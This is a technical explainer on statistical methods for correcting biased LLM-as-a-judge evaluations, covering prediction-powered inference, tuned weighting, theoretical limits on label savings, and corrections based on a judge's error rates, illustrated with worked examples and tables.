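Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of data, and the developer doesn't need to know the judge's bias in advance. The name dates from 2023, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that an equivalent method for older text metrics appeared in 2018. It works like this:

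1. Draw 100 of the 805 prompts at random, and have people choose between the two answers to each.
2. Have the judge compare the answers to all 805.
3. Average the judge's verdicts on the 705 prompts without human labels. Say the tested model wins 56%.
4. Compare the two win rates on the labelled prompts. Say the model wins 47% by human label and 54% by the judge's verdict, a human-minus-judge gap of −7 points.
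5. Add the gap to the judge's average: 56 − 7 = 49%.

On average, the judge's bias raises the 56% and the 54% equally, so it cancels out. For this to hold, the labelled prompts must be a random sample. If people label only the pairs on which the judge was unsure, the gap on those pairs may not represent the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results, and proposes a ranking method without this assumption.

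With *n* labelled and *N* unlabelled prompts, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = Var(judge)/*N* + Var(human − judge)/*n*

Suppose a judge agrees with the human labels on 70% of prompts, and the judge and the humans each prefer the tested model on half the prompts. The judge's verdicts then have a variance of 0.25. The human-minus-judge gap is +1 or −1 on 30% of prompts and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.30. The variance of the corrected win rate is 0.25/705 + 0.30/100 = 0.00335, which gives a standard error of 5.8 points.

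That is worse than the 5.0-point error from using the human labels alone. Averaging the judge's verdicts over all 805 prompts in step 3 lowers the error to 5.4 points, which is still worse. With the 705 unlabelled prompts, this plain correction beats the human labels alone only if the judge agrees with them more than about 79% of the time.

### Weighting the judge by its usefulness

The same estimate of 49% can also be written as 47 + (56 − 54). In this form, it is the human win rate plus a small adjustment, because the judge's verdicts suggest that the unlabelled prompts suited the model slightly better. (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's corrected average for random subsamples works in much the same way.) A weak judge's adjustment is mostly noise, so the tuned version multiplies it by a weight, λ:

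estimate = human win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on unlabelled prompts − judge's win rate on labelled prompts)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight is Cov(human, judge)/((1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(judge)). For the judge with 70% agreement this is 0.35, so the estimate becomes 47 + 0.35 × 2 = 47.7%. The variance is then:

variance = Var(human)/*n* × (1 − ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*))

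Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With balanced preferences, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, or 0.4 in this case. The standard error falls to 4.6 points, the same as 116 human labels would give without a judge.

| Agreement | Plain correction | Tuned correction | 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.8 points | 4.6 points | 116 labels |
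| 85% | 4.3 points | 3.8 points | 175 labels |
| 95% | 2.9 points | 2.7 points | 344 labels |

At 70% agreement, the judge replaces 16 crowd labels that would cost about $5, which barely justifies spending a few dollars on the judging. It saves more when the labels come from experts. If an expert earns $35 an hour and spends three minutes on each pair, a label costs $1.75, so the judge saves nearly $30 at 70% agreement and about $130 at 85%.

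The agreement rate in these calculations is the judge's agreement with the labels the developer buys. AlpacaEval's published 69.2% is agreement with the majority of three crowd workers. Under the earlier simple model of the workers' votes, the judge would agree with a single worker only 64% of the time. Adding its verdicts to 100 single-worker labels would then make them as informative as 107 labels alone. A judge that always picked the better answer would raise that to only 125, because the workers' errors limit the correlation between its verdicts and their labels. Asking three people about each pair would raise the agreement, but under the same model, 300 labels on different prompts are more informative than three labels on each of 100 prompts.

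Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested these corrections on human votes from Chatbot Arena battles between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample and repeated this 1,000 times, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the human win rate. The tuned interval contained it about 90% of the time in all six.

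However, the tuned intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average. Each labelled sample had only 41 to 49 votes, and the ordinary formula gives intervals of 23 to 26 points from that many votes alone. The method therefore corrected the judges' scores, but the judges apparently added no precision to the human votes. Several of these judges correlated only weakly with the voters, and fewer than 50 labels are too few to estimate the best weight well.

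### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no scores and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method that uses only the scores and ignores the content of the prompts has a lower variance than the tuned correction. Even with unlimited automatically judged prompts, this correction makes each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without it.

The main theorem covers a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates. If the judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

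An example shows where the limit comes from. A model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge marks 90 of the 100 answers as a human expert would. The judge is most useful if it rejects all ten wrong answers and mistakenly rejects ten right ones. Even then, only half of its rejections are real failures, so ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead accepts all 100 answers, it still agrees with the expert 90% of the time, but its marks give no information about which answers are wrong.

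Dorner and colleagues show that a weak judge can do much worse than the theorem's best case. On questions with two possible answers, suppose the judge answers correctly only when the tested model does too. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge makes the same mistake and marks the answer correct. Each human label combined with the judge's scores is then worth at most 1.125 labels used alone. Such a judge also ranks stronger models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy, because the better a model is, the more often its correct answers contradict the judge's.

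On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, automatic judging could cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks increased the reduction in every case, but it was still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

The limit is less strict when the judge is better than the model being tested. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human label can be worth up to four without the judge. This could happen where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge.

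### Preferences instead of correct answers

Dorner and colleagues say their framework covers preference tests, but the assumption behind the factor of two means something different there. The tested model's score is now a win rate, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the model failed half its tasks. At that score, the assumption holds only if the judge agrees with people exactly 50% of the time, which would make the judge useless. A judge with 90% agreement would break the assumption and could make each human label worth up to 2.8 labels used without a judge.

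The assumption does hold for lopsided contests. If the judge agrees with people 85% of the time, a model that beats an old reference model 90% of the time meets the assumption. So does a model that wins only 10% of the time, since swapping wins and losses doesn't change the calculation. Both meet it because the contest is uneven, which has little to do with whether the judge is less capable than the model.

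The more general limit, 1/(1 − ρ²), applies to preferences without this difficulty. With balanced preferences, the judge must agree with people about 85% of the time to halve the number of human labels needed. On MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with the experts' majority vote, excluding ties, and found that using GPT-4 could reduce the number of labels needed by nearly a factor of two for some models, but never by the full factor. This roughly matches the formula, since GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes without ties. For models of similar quality, where agreement was closer to 70%, the formula gives a factor of only 1.2.

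### Correction by the judge's error rates

An older method, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests, estimates two error rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is how often the judge picks the tested model's answer when people prefer it. The false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the judge picks that answer when people prefer the other one. The corrected score is:

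corrected win rate = (judge's win rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 30% and a judge-reported win rate of 55%, the corrected win rate is (55 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends this method and shows that uncorrected scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. With the rates above, the uncorrected score is accurate only at a true win rate of 60%, where the two errors cancel.

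Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies the random error in all three estimates. With 100 labels and 70% agreement, the corrected win rate has a standard error of 12.4 points, two and a half times that of the human labels alone. At 85% agreement, the standard error is still 5.8 points. In Chen and colleagues' test on Arena votes, this method's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they barely narrow down the win rate.

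*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. The method also works for a claim that people prefer the tested model more than half the time. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%, a true win rate of 50% gives an expected judge score of 55%, which is the starting threshold. The test adds a margin for chance error, including error in the two rates. With 100 labels split evenly between the two rates and 705 judged prompts, the threshold at the 5% level is about 63%. People would have to prefer the model about 65% of the time for its expected score to reach that threshold. A test using only the 100 human labels needs a human win rate of 58%.

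If the developer knew the two rates exactly, the judge's threshold would fall to 58%, which corresponds to a true win rate of 56%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the rates the "oracle gap". They also derive that, with balanced preferences and equal error rates, their test is more powerful than human labels alone only if the judge agrees with people more than about 85% of the time. At that level of agreement, the tuned correction doubles the value of each label. In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, prediction-powered methods usually had more power than their test. They present their method mainly as a way to diagnose a judge, and they leave open what to do when people disagree about the right label.

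In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to narrow this gap by ruling out implausible error rates. Their method searches for the true score, TPR and FPR that best explain the human labels and the judge's verdicts, keeping TPR and FPR within 75% intervals estimated from the labelled sample. If people preferred the tested model on 50 prompts and the judge agreed on 35 of them, the method restricts the TPR to between about 62% and 76%.

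This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and setting separate limits for each group increased the reduction to about 30% in the best case. The gains were largest with few labels. The limits also introduce some bias, because a 75% interval misses the true rate about a quarter of the time. If a developer fixes the rates at wrong values, more data does not remove the resulting bias, and the unrestricted method eventually becomes more accurate. The experiments measured toxicity errors and unsafe answers, so the gains may differ for preferences.

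Their formulas also show that knowing the judge's error rates exactly would make 100 labels as informative as 213, compared with 116 for the tuned correction, given 705 other judged prompts and 70% agreement. This is consistent with Dorner and colleagues' limit, because the error rates would have to come from outside the sample. The larger gain explains why developers are tempted to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model.

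### Error rates that differ between models

Reusing error rates is safe only if the judge's mistakes depend on nothing except which answer people prefer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes this when it argues that the method stays valid on new answers. The assumption probably fails for AlpacaEval's judges, because their verdicts also depend on length, style and whether a related model wrote the answer.

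The earlier example of a judge that favours long answers, where the true win rates are 60% for short answers and 40% for long ones, shows the danger:

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's win rate | Corrected with shared rates | Corrected with own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 70% | 10% | 46% | 43% | 60% |
| Long answers | 90% | 30% | 54% | 57% | 40% |

Pooling equal numbers of labels from both models gives a TPR of 78% and an FPR of 22%. Correcting with these shared rates widens the long-answer model's false lead from 8 points to 14. Correcting each model with its own rates recovers the true win rates.

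Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
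| Shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Tuned prediction-powered correction | −0.9 | +14.9 |

With shared rates, the 95% interval for biology ran from −49 to −19 points, entirely on the wrong side of zero. Separate rates removed this false confidence but widened the interval to between −64 and +53. The tuned correction got the direction right in biology but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. The overstatement was similar with the second judge, so the cause may be an unlucky sample of human-marked answers.

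Fiedler recommends checking TPR − FPR for each model before sharing rates between models, and treating a clear difference as a warning. This check would have revealed the biology failure, where TPR − FPR was 9 points for Gemma and 38 for Qwen. It would not reveal the problem in the example with long and short answers, where TPR − FPR is 60 points for both models. Fiedler says the check is necessary but not sufficient, and also recommends reporting the underlying rates. Comparing the TPRs and FPRs separately would reveal the problem, although with 50 labels behind each rate, the 20-point differences in the example would be only about 2.5 standard errors.

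Chen and colleagues' Arena data suggest that such differences are common. GPT-4o mini correctly identified 74% of Claude's losses to Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 44% of its losses to Qwen3 235B. Each figure is based on a few dozen votes, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

The tuned prediction-powered correction avoids the problem by using new labels for each model, which is expensive when there are many models. Labelling 100 comparisons for each of 20 models would cost about $600 with crowd workers. A cheaper plan is to use the judge to pick the top two models, then have people compare those models' answers directly. Each label then gives information about both models, and the same correction applies to their head-to-head win rate.

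*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes estimating error rates without human labels, using the pattern of agreement among several imperfect labellers. This requires the labellers' errors to be independent after accounting for the true label and features of the text, such as its difficulty. If three judges all favour polished answers, they will share many wrong verdicts, and that agreement will raise the method's estimates of their accuracy unless those features capture the polish.
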